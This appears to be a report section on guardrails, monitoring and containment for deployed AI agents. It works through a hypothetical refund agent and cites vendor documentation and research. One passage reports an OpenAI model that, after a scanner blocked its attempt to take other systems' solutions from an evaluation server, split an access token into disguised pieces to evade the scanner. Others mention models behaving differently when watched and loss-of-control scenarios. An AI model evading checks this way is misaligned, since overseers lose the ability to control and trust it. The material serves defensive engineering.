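When an agent calls a tool, a check can apply a fixed rule to the structured data in the call. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example policy that lets only a user called John process refunds, and only up to $500. The policy, written in a rule language called Cedar, names the user, the tool and the gateway (software that sits between the agent and its tools), and sets a condition on the amount. Cedar denies any call that no rule permits, and any call that a rule forbids, even if other rules permit it.

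In the example, the English requirement is "$500 or less", but the code checks for less than $500, so John could not refund exactly $500. Somebody has to translate every written policy into code, and a mistake this small can go unnoticed until the tool refuses a customer's valid request.

A Cedar rule can only allow or deny an action. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a research language with more responses. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions, and an enforcement, which applies only when all the conditions are true. The enforcement can ask the user, stop the task, run a preset action, or tell the model which rule it was about to break and have it plan again. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user first.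 The agent sends the money without asking if Bob is the user's son, but waits for the user's answer if he is a new colleague.

Fixed rules are fast. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed several rule-based checks with a dummy in place of the language model, to exclude the model's own delay. The slowest kind, which searches the prompt for sensitive patterns, took about 0.24 milliseconds on average.

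A rule's decision is also easy to explain, since the log can hold the rule's name and the two numbers it compared. But a rule can test only the facts that the harness passes to it, and it covers only dangers that its author thought of in advance.

### Trained classifiers

Nobody can list every way of writing a threat, so developers use classifiers for free text. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories, often with a confidence score. The deployer sets a threshold, and the guardrail blocks any text that scores above it.

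Microsoft's filter runs the prompt and the reply through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades the severity in each category as safe, low, medium or high. A blocked prompt returns an error, and a blocked reply carries a marker that the application has to check for. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a similar service that classifies text by confidence level in each of six categories.

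Raising the filter's threshold blocks fewer ordinary customers but lets more harmful text through. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends starting with a plausible value such as 0.7, letting the filter score real traffic for days or weeks without blocking anything, and then having people label samples with high, middle and low scores. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* advises deployers to test known safe queries and raise the threshold if the filter blocks too many.

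None of Microsoft's four harm categories would have caught a wrong refund, because a polite email about $120 is not violent or hateful. Microsoft also offers a groundedness check, which flags replies that do not match their source material. That check would probably have passed the refunds too, because the error was in the page the agent had retrieved, and its replies matched that page.

A classifier outputs a category and perhaps a score, so an investigator can see that a message scored 0.83 for violence, but not which words were responsible.

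### A second language model

Suppose the retailer's policy allows late refunds if the customer was ill. The order record has no field for illness, and no standard classifier detects it. A second language model can read the policy, the conversation and the proposed refund, and judge whether the policy allows the refund. NVIDIA's library includes "self check" rails that work this way. In *OSGuard*, the second model labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, and gives a short reason. The "unrelated" label is useful when an agent strays from its task, because it can flag actions that are harmless in themselves but that nobody asked for.

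Guard models slow the system down. The one in *StepGuard* (2026) takes 600 milliseconds per check and generates about 196 tokens (word fragments). That is roughly 2,500 times as long as the pattern search above takes, though the two figures come from different test setups. On AgentDojo, a test of agents under prompt injection, the agent needed 4.22 checks per task. These added 2.5 seconds, or 7 per cent of the total, because the tasks themselves took about 35 seconds. A customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice that delay, but a chatbot that otherwise replies within a second would feel much slower.

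Running several checks at once can save time, but NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* warns against it when one of the checks changes the text. If one check masks a card number while another reads the same text, the result can depend on which finishes first.

A second model also has some of the first model's faults. It can misread a policy, give different answers to the same question, or follow a command hidden in the text it is checking. The reason it gives is also generated text, and may not describe what produced the verdict. If it reads the same outdated page as the refund agent, it will approve the same 400 refunds. To prevent this, the retailer would have to give it a current copy of the policy from somewhere other than the search index.

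| | Fixed rule | Trained classifier | Second language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Under a millisecond in the test above | Usually between the other two | About 0.6 seconds per check in *StepGuard* |
| **Running cost** | Close to nothing; the work is in writing the rules | One call to a smaller model | About 825 generated tokens per task in *StepGuard* |
| **Coverage** | Exact facts, such as amounts and accounts | Kinds of text it has learned to recognise | Anything the policy can describe in words |
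| **Explanation** | The rule and the values it compared | A category and perhaps a score | A written reason, which may be wrong |

The three also work together. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes how a deployer can use a classifier's score as a condition in a fixed rule at the gateway. The retailer could refuse any refund call whose text scores high for prompt injection, and still enforce the refund limits with ordinary arithmetic.

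### A rule for the refund agent

The retailer normally pays about $500 an hour in genuine refunds. It could keep the $200 limit and add a $1,000 limit on total refunds in any hour.

```
rule refund_limits, version 1
when the agent proposes issue_refund(order, amount):
    hour_total = refunds paid in the last 60 minutes (from the payment ledger)
    if amount > 200:
        refuse, reason "over the single-refund limit"
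    else if hour_total + amount > 1000:
        hold for the supervisor, reason "over the hourly limit"
    else:
        allow
```

Suppose the 400 wrong refunds are $120 each and arrive evenly over a ten-hour day, one every 90 seconds. We can ignore the genuine refunds for now.

| Wrong refund | Paid in the last hour | Is the amount over $200? | Total if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $0 | No | $120 | Allow |
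| 2nd | $120 | No | $240 | Allow |
| 8th | $840 | No | $960 | Allow |
| 9th | $960 | No | $1,080 | Hold |

The answer to the first test is "no" for all 400 refunds, so the retailer would pay out the full $48,000 under a rule with only that test. The hourly test holds the ninth refund, 12 minutes after the first. If the supervisor sees the mistake and pauses the tool, the retailer loses $960.

If nobody investigates, old payments drop out of the hourly total and new ones replace them. About eight wrong refunds go out every hour, a loss of around $9,600 a day. Genuine refunds count towards the same total, so the first hold happens sooner, but honest customers also have to wait.

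Like the $2,000 daily trigger, the hourly limit misses a slow failure. One wrong refund an hour totals only about $620. The rule also misses the split $350 refund unless the first test adds up all refunds on the same order.

For the rule to work, the hourly total has to come from the payment ledger, because the agent could get it wrong. According to AWS, each Cedar policy depends only on the user, tool, gateway, call details and login information it receives, so other software would apparently have to calculate the total and pass it in. The software also has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, if $840 has gone out and two requests for $120 arrive together, both pass because each alone would bring the total to $960, and the hour ends at $1,080.

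### How well guardrails do in tests

Researchers usually report how many harmful runs a guardrail catches and how many harmless runs it interrupts. *DreamGuard* (2026) defines its safety rate as the share of unsafe runs in which the guardrail intervenes at least once before the run ends, and its false positive rate as the share of safe runs in which it intervenes. The safety rate counts an intervention as a success even if it comes one step after the agent has made a harmful payment, so it can overstate the share of harm prevented.

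Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 requests for risky code, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. By their counts, the agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 per cent. Their headline figure is over 90 per cent. The difference seems to come from two kinds of risk in which the agent ran code without the flaw the request asked for, so the rules had nothing to flag. Leaving those out gives 91 per cent.

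People then inspected the 333 flagged programs and let the 58 harmless ones run, so about one in six flags was a false alarm. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that they then tested. The result therefore shows that fixed rules can stop dangers the rule writers know about, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

Wang and colleagues also tested an agent that controls a robotic arm, using SafeAgentBench, a set of household tasks that includes pouring water on a laptop. The agent completed up to 79 per cent of the dangerous tasks in a category without rules, and none in any of the ten categories with them. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent, a loss of about one in every 13 that it would otherwise have finished. They report that the rules added a delay of milliseconds.

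OpenAI's o1 model also wrote some of the rules, since writing them by hand takes effort. Its rules caught 87 per cent of risky code in cases it had not seen. They prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

Naik and colleagues tested six models as ordinary business agents on their benchmark of 580 scenarios, 118 of them in customer service. The best model handled 74.8 per cent correctly. The researchers added three checks on tool calls, for bad arguments, skipped steps and pointless calls. These checks rescued 19.9 per cent of the failed runs and wrongly interfered with 0.5 per cent.

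The false positive rate was low, but four out of five failures remained. Many of the failures were mistakes that weren't dangerous. The stronger models mostly failed by leaving out a required tool call, such as checking for conflicts before booking a meeting. A similar check could still be useful to the retailer, by requiring the agent to look up an order before refunding it. Most of the researchers work at Vectara, which makes one of the three agent frameworks in the benchmark, though they built these checks in a competing one.

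These percentages can't be ranked against each other because the tests count different things. The tests also use fixed sets of cases, and determined attackers can find ways around every kind of guardrail, so results in use may well be worse.

### When the check itself is down

Guardrail software sometimes stops responding. A system that then continues without the check fails open, and one that refuses the request fails closed.

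Vendors differ on what happens when a filter can't check a request. Microsoft's content filter fails open, meaning that the request goes through unfiltered if the filter is down or too slow. The response still carries a success code, and the deployer's software has to look inside it for an error message. Google's Model Armor integration also skips the check if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error. Redpanda, a data-software company, has a gateway for AI agents that rejects any request it cannot check. MuleSoft, whose software connects companies' systems, lets the customer choose. By default, it rejects the request if the guardrail doesn't answer within five seconds.

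Whether to fail open or closed depends on which mistake does more harm. If the payment check is down, the refund tool should fail closed, because customers can wait an hour for $120. A filter for rude language in emails could fail open, since one rude email probably does less damage than a help desk that can't reply. The ambulance agent needs its manual backup either way, since failing closed stops dispatch and failing open could send an ambulance to the wrong address.

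Failing open may also go unnoticed, because customers don't complain about a missing filter the way they do about stopped refunds. A deployer that chooses to fail open should therefore raise an alarm whenever a request goes through unchecked.

A filter can also work correctly but block nothing because it is set only to inspect. The command that connects Google's project-wide settings to its agent platform starts the filter in inspect-only mode, and the deployer has to turn on blocking separately. AWS has a similar setting that applies to all of a gateway's rules at once, so an engineer who uses it to test one new rule also stops the other rules from blocking. Sending one forbidden request after each settings change would reveal both problems.

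### Changing the rules during an incident

Once staff trace the refunds to the outdated page, they can write an emergency rule that holds any refund based on it. In Cedar, they can do this without changing the existing rules, because a rule that forbids a call overrides all the others. If the new rule is a mistake, removing it restores the old behaviour. AWS says changes take effect within a few seconds.

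A rushed rule can do damage, so someone should test it first. AWS lets a deployer run a new rule on live traffic without enforcing it, and counts how many decisions it would have changed. For a routine rule, AWS treats a steady count of zero as a sign that enforcement will not disrupt current traffic. But an emergency rule is supposed to change decisions, so a count of zero would mean that it fails to catch the mistaken refunds.

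Days of live testing are also too long when losses continue. The retailer can instead run the rule against yesterday's refunds, which might take minutes. Suppose 400 of yesterday's 500 refunds were wrong. A rule that holds every refund over $100 would have caught 260 of the wrong refunds and delayed 10 good ones. A rule that holds refunds based on the old page would have caught all 400 and delayed 5 good ones. The second rule is better, but it works only if the harness passes the page's identity to the check. If it doesn't, the first rule is still useful while an engineer adds that information. If yesterday's records are missing, the supervisor can hold every refund.

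Each version of a rule needs a number, an author and a time, and the system should log every decision, including refusals, with the version it used. Otherwise nobody will know later whether a refund at 2:14 p.m. went out under the old rule or the new one. For classifiers, the log also has to keep the original score, because the model can change while the rule stays the same. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically. A message that scored 0.68 during the incident might score 0.74 a month later, crossing a 0.7 threshold even though the retailer changed nothing.

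An emergency rule should also have an owner and a review date. People write these rules in a hurry, for one situation, and a forgotten one can delay good refunds for months. It is safer to keep the rule in force until the owner renews or removes it than to let it expire automatically, because the wrong refunds could start again if the page is still in the index. The same applies to rules that software writes after an incident, as in *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), since a model can make a rule too broad as easily as an engineer can.

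Before deleting the rule, the owner can switch it back to logging only, so that it blocks nothing but still records every refund it would have held. If it keeps recording refunds based on the old page after the web team has supposedly removed it, the repair did not work.

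## How are the few dangerous events found in heavy traffic?

A guardrail checks one message or one tool call at a time, and each of the 400 wrong refunds passed. To find such events, a company has to review its systems' past activity, but a busy service records far more than its staff can read. Surfacing means selecting the events in this activity that a person or a stronger check should examine.

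### From records to a short list

Software collects events, such as prompts, replies, tool calls and entries in the payment ledger. A check that uses little compute scores each one. The software then groups related events, so that 50 alerts about the same account reach a reviewer as one case, and ranks the groups. The highest-ranked groups go to a stronger check or a person, and whoever decides a case records the decision and the reason.

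Alerts should be ranked by possible damage as well as likelihood. An alert that is 90 per cent likely to be one wrong $120 refund has an expected loss of $108. An alert that is only 5 per cent likely to be a fault costing $48,000 has an expected loss of $2,400, so it should come first. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies in four other countries also advise prioritising cases where a guardrail fired or a human reviewer refused an action.

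The last step is easy to neglect. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected practitioners' views for NIST from three workshops and 87 papers, and one complaint was that nobody knows the plan once software detects an anomaly. Recording decisions also lets a team measure what share of alerts was correct, which it needs to know before changing a threshold.

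### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A first check catches 95 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. A second check examines only those flagged sessions, and keeps 90 per cent of the true alerts and 2 per cent of the false ones.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that is harmful |
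|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second check | About 86 | About 200 | 30% |

The first check correctly clears 99 per cent of harmless sessions, but more than 99 per cent of its alerts are false because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, 210 people would need an eight-hour day to review all 10,094. Six people could review the alerts that remain after the second check in the same time.

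This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, but in practice the second is often more likely to flag a harmless session that the first has flagged than one it hasn't. For example, almost any check will flag an engineer who asks an agent to search a codebase for leaked passwords. If the second check keeps half of the first one's false alerts, reviewers get about 5,000 false alerts, and fewer than 2 per cent of all the alerts they get are correct.

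A second check can have this problem even if it tests well on ordinary traffic. With a 2 per cent false alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 20,000 sessions a day if run on all traffic. Those could include all 9,999 sessions that the first check wrongly flagged, in which case the second check would remove no false alerts. Engineers should therefore test the second check on the first check's mistakes and give it information that the first check lacked.

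Shared errors do less damage among the harmful sessions. If the second check alone would miss ten of the 100, and the first check already missed five of those ten, the second check loses only five more, leaving 90 instead of 86.

Counting missed sessions is harder than counting false alerts. In the example, five of the 989,906 sessions that the first check did not flag are harmful. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of the unflagged sessions at random has about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a harmful one. A team can get a better estimate by running staged attacks through the system and counting how many produce an alert, although this only measures attacks that somebody thought to stage.

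### The signals

Guardrails use classifier scores to block text, and the same scores can help select events for the review list. The threshold for review can be lower than for blocking, since a false alarm takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time and does not stop a customer's refund.

Another signal is a departure from an agent's usual behaviour. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend comparing agents with a behavioural baseline, and comparing what an agent said it would do with what it did. They also describe a scenario in which a baseline can fail. An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and uses the agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. A baseline can also include errors. If the retailer first measures normal refunds while the outdated page is in the index, it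 will count the wrong refunds as normal.

Canaries, the planted decoys that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend, largely avoid the base-rate problem because legitimate work should never touch them. The retailer could put an invented order in its database and raise an alarm if anyone looks it up. An employee testing the database might trigger the alarm by accident, but false alarms should be few. The decoy would catch an agent browsing orders it has no reason to open, but not the refund fault, because in that case the agent opened only the orders that customers asked about.

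Users sometimes report failures that the software doesn't detect. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, write that users of Claude Research, Anthropic's system of cooperating search agents, complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The cause could have been poor search queries, a bad choice of websites or a failing tool, and Anthropic's engineers located the failures only after they added tracing. Customers also have little reason to report errors that benefit them, such as wrongly receiving $120, so the retailer would hear far sooner about an agent that refused valid refunds.

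Finally, some alerts come from outside the organisation. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) reports that when OpenAI agents under evaluation carried out an attack in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. In another evaluation, however, the UK AI Security Institute's own monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the Institute contained the incident within an hour.

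### Finding the refunds in totals

Each of the 400 refund conversations shows a polite customer, a real order and a policy page that supports the refund, so a reviewer would find the evidence only by looking at the conversations together.

If all 400 wrong refunds go out in one day, the daily total is enough to detect them, because the retailer normally pays about 100 refunds a day. Ten wrong refunds a day for 40 days are harder to detect, because the daily total normally varies by about that much. When customers ask for refunds independently of each other, the standard deviation of the count is about its square root, which is ten for 100 refunds.

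| Period | Genuine refunds expected | Usual variation | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 days | 700 | 26 | 70 |
| 40 days | 4,000 | 63 | 400 |

On any single day, ten extra refunds look like normal variation. After a week, the excess is more than two and a half times the usual variation, which is enough to investigate. After 40 days it is unmistakable, but by then the retailer has lost $48,000. Real refunds also rise after holidays and sales, so detection would probably take longer.

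Grouping events helps more than waiting. If the harness records which policy page the agent retrieved, the software can count refunds by page. The count for the outdated page then rises from zero to ten on the first day, and a reviewer can open the page and see that it is old.

Nobody knows in advance that the page is what matters, so the software also has to group refunds by product, customer, model version and many other fields. With so many groups, false alerts become a problem again. If the software watches 1,000 groups, and each crosses its alert threshold by chance on one day in 100, reviewers get about ten false alerts a day. Ranking the groups by the money involved would help reviewers choose where to start.

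### Grouping conversations while protecting privacy

Conversations don't have separate fields for page and amount as refund records do, so a model can write a short summary of each one, leaving out names and order numbers. Other software converts each summary into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to summaries with similar meanings, and groups the summaries whose lists are similar. Staff can then read each group's label, such as "asks for a refund after the deadline", and the number of conversations in it without opening anyone's messages.

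Anthropic's monitoring tool Clio provides this kind of aggregated view. Rao and colleagues quote its developers on a trade-off between privacy and granularity. If the retailer hides every group with fewer than 50 conversations, so that no label can identify a customer, it will still see 100 harmful conversations about the same scheme, but it will see none of them if each is about a different scheme. Grouping is therefore better at finding an unexpected pattern of use than at finding a single dangerous session.

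Clio's developers also warn that the tool cannot determine for certain what a user intended, and that patterns found in one AI system may not hold in another. A group of people asking how to get a refund without a receipt could include both fraudsters and people who lost their receipts. Somebody may have to read individual conversations to tell them apart, so the company needs rules about who may do that and when.

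### Two-stage detection at Uber

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agentic AI Detection and Response, a system that Uber uses to monitor its employees' AI agents, including the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. By the time of the paper, the system had run for more than ten months and reached over 7,200 computers, and it was processing more than 10,000 sessions a day. Most of the researchers work at Uber, so these are largely the company's own results.

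Once an hour, a small program on each computer reads the coding tools' session files. It reconstructs the user's request, the agent's written reasoning, and the agent's tool calls and their results. Conventional security software might record that an agent read a password file, but not that the user had only asked it to summarise a support ticket.

A language model, GPT-4o in the tests, then screens every session and passes on any it cannot clearly classify as harmless. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, examines those sessions more closely. It can look up a tool's source code, a catalogue of known attacks and the company's policies. Without the source code, the system caught 57 per cent of attacks instead of 67 per cent, which suggests that it helps to give a second check information the first did not have.

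Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them attacks. The detector ADR caught 28 of the attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three other detectors each caught between 8 and 17 attacks and raised between 30 and 40 false alarms.

At Uber, analysts labelled 49 per cent of the alerts false, 34 per cent real, and 17 per cent real but not malicious, mostly because Uber's own security testers had caused them. The researchers attribute most false alerts to complex sessions, such as those analysing large codebases, and describe many as cautious referrals. Base rates probably also explain much of the difference between Uber and the benchmark. About one in seven benchmark tasks was an attack, while most kinds of attack are extremely rare at Uber. The benchmark's 260 harmless tasks are also too few to rule out a small error rate. A detector that wrongly flags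 0.5 per cent of harmless sessions would still raise no false alerts on 260 such tasks about one time in four, but at 10,000 sessions a day it would raise about 50.

The screening step saves money but misses some attacks. When the researchers skipped it and sent every task to the second model, the share of attacks caught rose from 67 to about 80 per cent. There were also two false alarms, the cost rose from 2.4 to 3.1 cents per task, and the average time rose from 18.5 to 28.1 seconds. The first model had therefore discarded attacks that the second would have recognised, even though it was instructed to pass on anything doubtful. At a million sessions a day, skipping the screening step would cost about $7,000 more per day, which a bank might be willing to pay but a small retailer could not afford.

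ADR caught only one of the five benchmark attacks that abused an agent's permissions. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, but this category is close to the refund agent's situation because in both, the account is allowed to take the harmful action.

Most of the real alerts at Uber involved passwords and access keys that employees had accidentally shared outside the company's network. There were too many for people to review, and the secret had often already left the network by the time an alert appeared. Uber therefore added a guardrail that searches each prompt for patterns typical of secrets and can block the prompt before it reaches the agent. It flagged 212 different strings, of which 206 were real secrets. A fixed rule was enough because access keys have recognisable forms.

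### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

Some harmful sessions consist of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods. While working on a problem, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the server that evaluated them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it recognised an access token in the model's code. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces that the program rejoined when it ran, so the scanned code never contained the whole token.

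OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the sequence of actions so far for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the session and decides whether to continue. The user knows what the task requires but may also be impatient for the result.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that those they missed were all of low severity, but it gives no rates. The model did not necessarily repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, which makes the comparison less exact. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, but a grader who considered what it would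 have done might not rate it as low severity.

Long sessions also give a monitor more chances to be wrong. If it reviews a session after each of 1,000 steps, with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one needless pause is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. OpenAI says that its first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It also reported seeing no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited access, though the post does not give the number of sessions.

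### Where to watch

The four monitoring layers in the October practices omit identity, which the Mitiga co-founder objected to. The refund case shows what each layer can contribute and what identity would add.

| Layer | What it records | What the wrong refunds look like there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, replies, written reasoning | Polite exchanges and a faithful reading of the policy page |
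| Harness | Tool calls, results, refusals | Valid calls under $200, with the page's name if the harness logs it |
| Host computer | Programs and files | Nothing unusual |
| Network | Connections and data sent | Normal traffic to the payment provider |
| Identity | Accounts, tokens, permission changes | The agent's account, used as intended but more often |

The criticism matters most when a supplier hosts the agent, because the customer then has only its own systems' logs. The co-founder recommends in TechRadar that customers use those logs to build a baseline for each agent identity and to check the agent's own account of events. The customer's inventory then has to cover every identity its agents use. Saul (2026), in slides for NIST's May workshop, lists these identities as roles, keys, service accounts and the tokens that let one service act for another.

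Other official guidance covers part of this gap. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell operators to log changes in identity and privilege, and to audit them regularly for impersonation and misconfiguration. They also recommend several independent monitors that compare an agent's reports with system logs. But identity logs would not have explained the refunds, because the right account used the right permission. An investigator would still need the harness log to find the old page.

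ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop also wanted more data from models' reasoning and made such records a technical priority. The token case supports this priority, because OpenAI's model wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner. But a company cannot count on a model to reveal its aims this way. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that a model could appear cooperative when it is monitored and pursue other aims when detection seems unlikely.

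They also found more ordinary obstacles. Logs are often scattered across systems, so the retailer may have the conversation in one database and the refund in another, with no shared number to connect them. Checking long agent tasks is expensive. Teams often lack reliable examples of correct behaviour to compare outputs with. Some employees also use AI services through personal accounts, and their employer may have no record of those sessions.

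## How is a harmful system contained and safely returned to use?

At 7 p.m. the retailer's daily report shows 500 refunds instead of the usual 100. The retailer has not yet set an hourly limit on refunds, and a wrong one has gone out every 90 seconds since the morning. The supervisor has to contain the incident (stop it from continuing or spreading) before she knows its cause. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), from the investor In-Q-Tel, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It therefore recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system during those weeks. The refund agent's plan could simply be to pause the refund tool and have staff pay refunds by hand.

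### Seven emergency controls

The retailer can stop the agent in several ways, listed roughly from narrowest to widest. The speeds are estimates, and apply only if someone has prepared the control and is allowed to use it.

| Control | Speed | Side effects | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one session | Seconds | One customer has to start again | All other sessions, and any payment already sent |
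| Disable a tool | Seconds to minutes | All customers wait for refunds | The agent's other tools, including email |
| Revoke a credential | Seconds to minutes, though some tokens work until they expire | Other programs that share the login stop working | Access through the agent's other credentials |
| Restrict users or uses | Minutes | Honest customers may lose access too | The fault, for everyone who still has access |
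| Roll back a prompt, index or model | Minutes to hours, if a saved version exists | Good changes made since then disappear | The agent, with all its permissions |
| Pause similar agents | Minutes, if the inventory is complete | Work that had no fault stops too | Any agent missing from the inventory |
| Shut the system down | Seconds to hours, depending on its design | All service stops | Jobs it started elsewhere, and copies outside the operator's control |

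The order can change with the setup. Revoking a payment login that the whole company shares does more damage than rolling back one index.

The retailer's best first step is to disable the refund tool, which the supervisor does before the agent issues a 401st wrong refund. Ending a session would stop only one of the 400 wrong refunds, and shutting down the agent would also stop it from answering questions about deliveries. With the tool disabled, the agent can still send email, so it might promise customers money that doesn't arrive. The harness should therefore answer each refund request with a message that staff will handle it.

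O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out an early version of this list for companies that develop the most capable models. Their toolkit has five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its features, restrictions on its uses, and shutdown. A developer can combine them, for example by capping prompts per hour for everyone except an emergency service. Shutdown includes a moratorium, under which the model stays off until an independent reviewer approves its return.

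Two of their invented scenarios show how keeping essential customers connected can fail. In one, attackers could break into the essential customers' accounts, so the developer removes everyone's access. In the other, an automatic limit cuts off most users when more than 3 per cent of responses are marked unsatisfactory, but the remaining customers still get unrelated answers to about 15 per cent of their requests. The executives are asleep, so the head of the duty team consults the playbook and shuts the model down without further approval.

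Shutting down a model can also break the products other companies have built on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many businesses depended on either. A developer with thousands of business customers would find it harder to withdraw a model, especially if its contracts promise a minimum uptime. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing exceptions into those contracts and agreeing on fallbacks with customers in advance, such as an older model or human operators. The toolkit also requires the developer to control access to the model, so it does not work once people have their own copies of the weights.

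The 2023 toolkit includes limits on tools, but no control for the credentials an agent holds with other companies' services. The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA added revoking credentials and pausing similar agents. The toolkit also contains little about prompts and search indexes, which the deployer usually controls.

### Containment by permission

When an intruder takes over a computer, a security team can often contain the damage by disconnecting the machine. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop doubted this would be enough for an agent with access to several tools and services. If the retailer disconnects the server that runs the refund agent, a second copy on another server can keep using the same payment login. A payment the agent has already scheduled with the provider will also go out. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*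 mentions code planted to reopen access later, which could undo the containment after the response has ended.

The workshop report identifies "authorization-scoped containment" as needing more attention. This means containing an agent by removing its permissions, wherever it runs. Staff list every credential the agent can use and revoke each one at the service that issued it. They can also remove only some permissions, such as the ability to issue refunds, while still letting the agent look up orders.

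Revoking access is harder when agents share accounts or start other agents. NHI Management Group, an industry group focused on accounts used by software, warns that revoking one session of a shared account may leave others active. If an agent has passed access to sub-agents, the team may have to simultaneously revoke the parent agent's identity and every credential issued under it. Otherwise, a sub-agent that still has access could keep issuing payments while staff revoke access for the others.

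Sometimes the operator can't revoke a leaked credential because only the account holder can cancel it, through the provider that issued it. The holder may not know about the leak. Lebanon24, summarising the BeyondTrust-sponsored article, gives the example of OpenCode, which told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had leaked. OpenCode said the leak affected 1.4 per cent of users. Some users reported unauthorised charges of between hundreds of dollars and $1,700 in one night. The article suggests measuring readiness by how quickly an organisation can identify every credential a given agent can use.

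Removing permissions works only while people control the services that grant them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They discuss far more serious events than wrong refunds, but a smaller version of the problem arises if an agent can create new accounts for itself.

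Some controls also have to work without waiting for a person. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, and a planned series of increasingly strong measures for an AI system that works against its operators. The paper covers only catastrophes, and its strongest measures include shutting down power supplies, but the distinction between these two cases is still useful to the retailer. A fixed hourly limit on refunds can stop a fault caused by an old page, but an agent trying to evade the limit could spread its refunds over several hours. Someone would then have to decide which permission to remove next and check whether the agent had found another route.

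### Stopping the harm without destroying the evidence

Deleting the old page might be the quickest way to stop the refunds, but it would prevent an investigator from seeing what the agent read or when the page entered the index. Restarting a server can erase its memory, and rolling back an index can overwrite the faulty version.

According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61*, NIST's 2012 guide listed six considerations for choosing a containment strategy, including the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence and the need to keep the service available. In the refund case, the wrong refunds cost $4,800 an hour, so spending ten minutes copying the index to preserve evidence before pausing the tool would cost $800. If there were only one wrong refund an hour, the same delay would cost about $20.

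The retailer can usually avoid this choice by starting with a control that changes very little:

1. Disable the refund tool, and leave the index, prompt and server as they are.
2. Stop automatic deletion, then copy the index, prompt, settings and logs. Record the model version and ask the developer to preserve its own records.
3. List what each of the agent's credentials can reach, then revoke any that the agent could misuse.
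4. End sessions, roll back the index and make other changes that could destroy evidence.

If the agent has reached someone else's systems or can still cause serious harm, the third step has to come first, even if doing so destroys some evidence.

O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes deliberately leave an attacker's access in place to learn who the attacker is and how to keep them out. Waiting is hard to justify when each minute costs $80 and there may be no attacker. Pausing payments while leaving the conversations open would preserve much of the same information.

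### Microsoft's three stages

Microsoft tells responders to contain the harm first and investigate in parallel. Its approach has three stages because a quick block takes less time than a lasting repair. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends defining who owns each stage and the conditions for starting and ending it.

In the first stage, responders block inputs they know to be harmful, apply filters or restrict access. They should be able to take at least one of these steps within an hour, even if they don't yet know the cause. An agent that handles money also needs an automatic limit, because an hour's delay would cost the retailer another $4,800.

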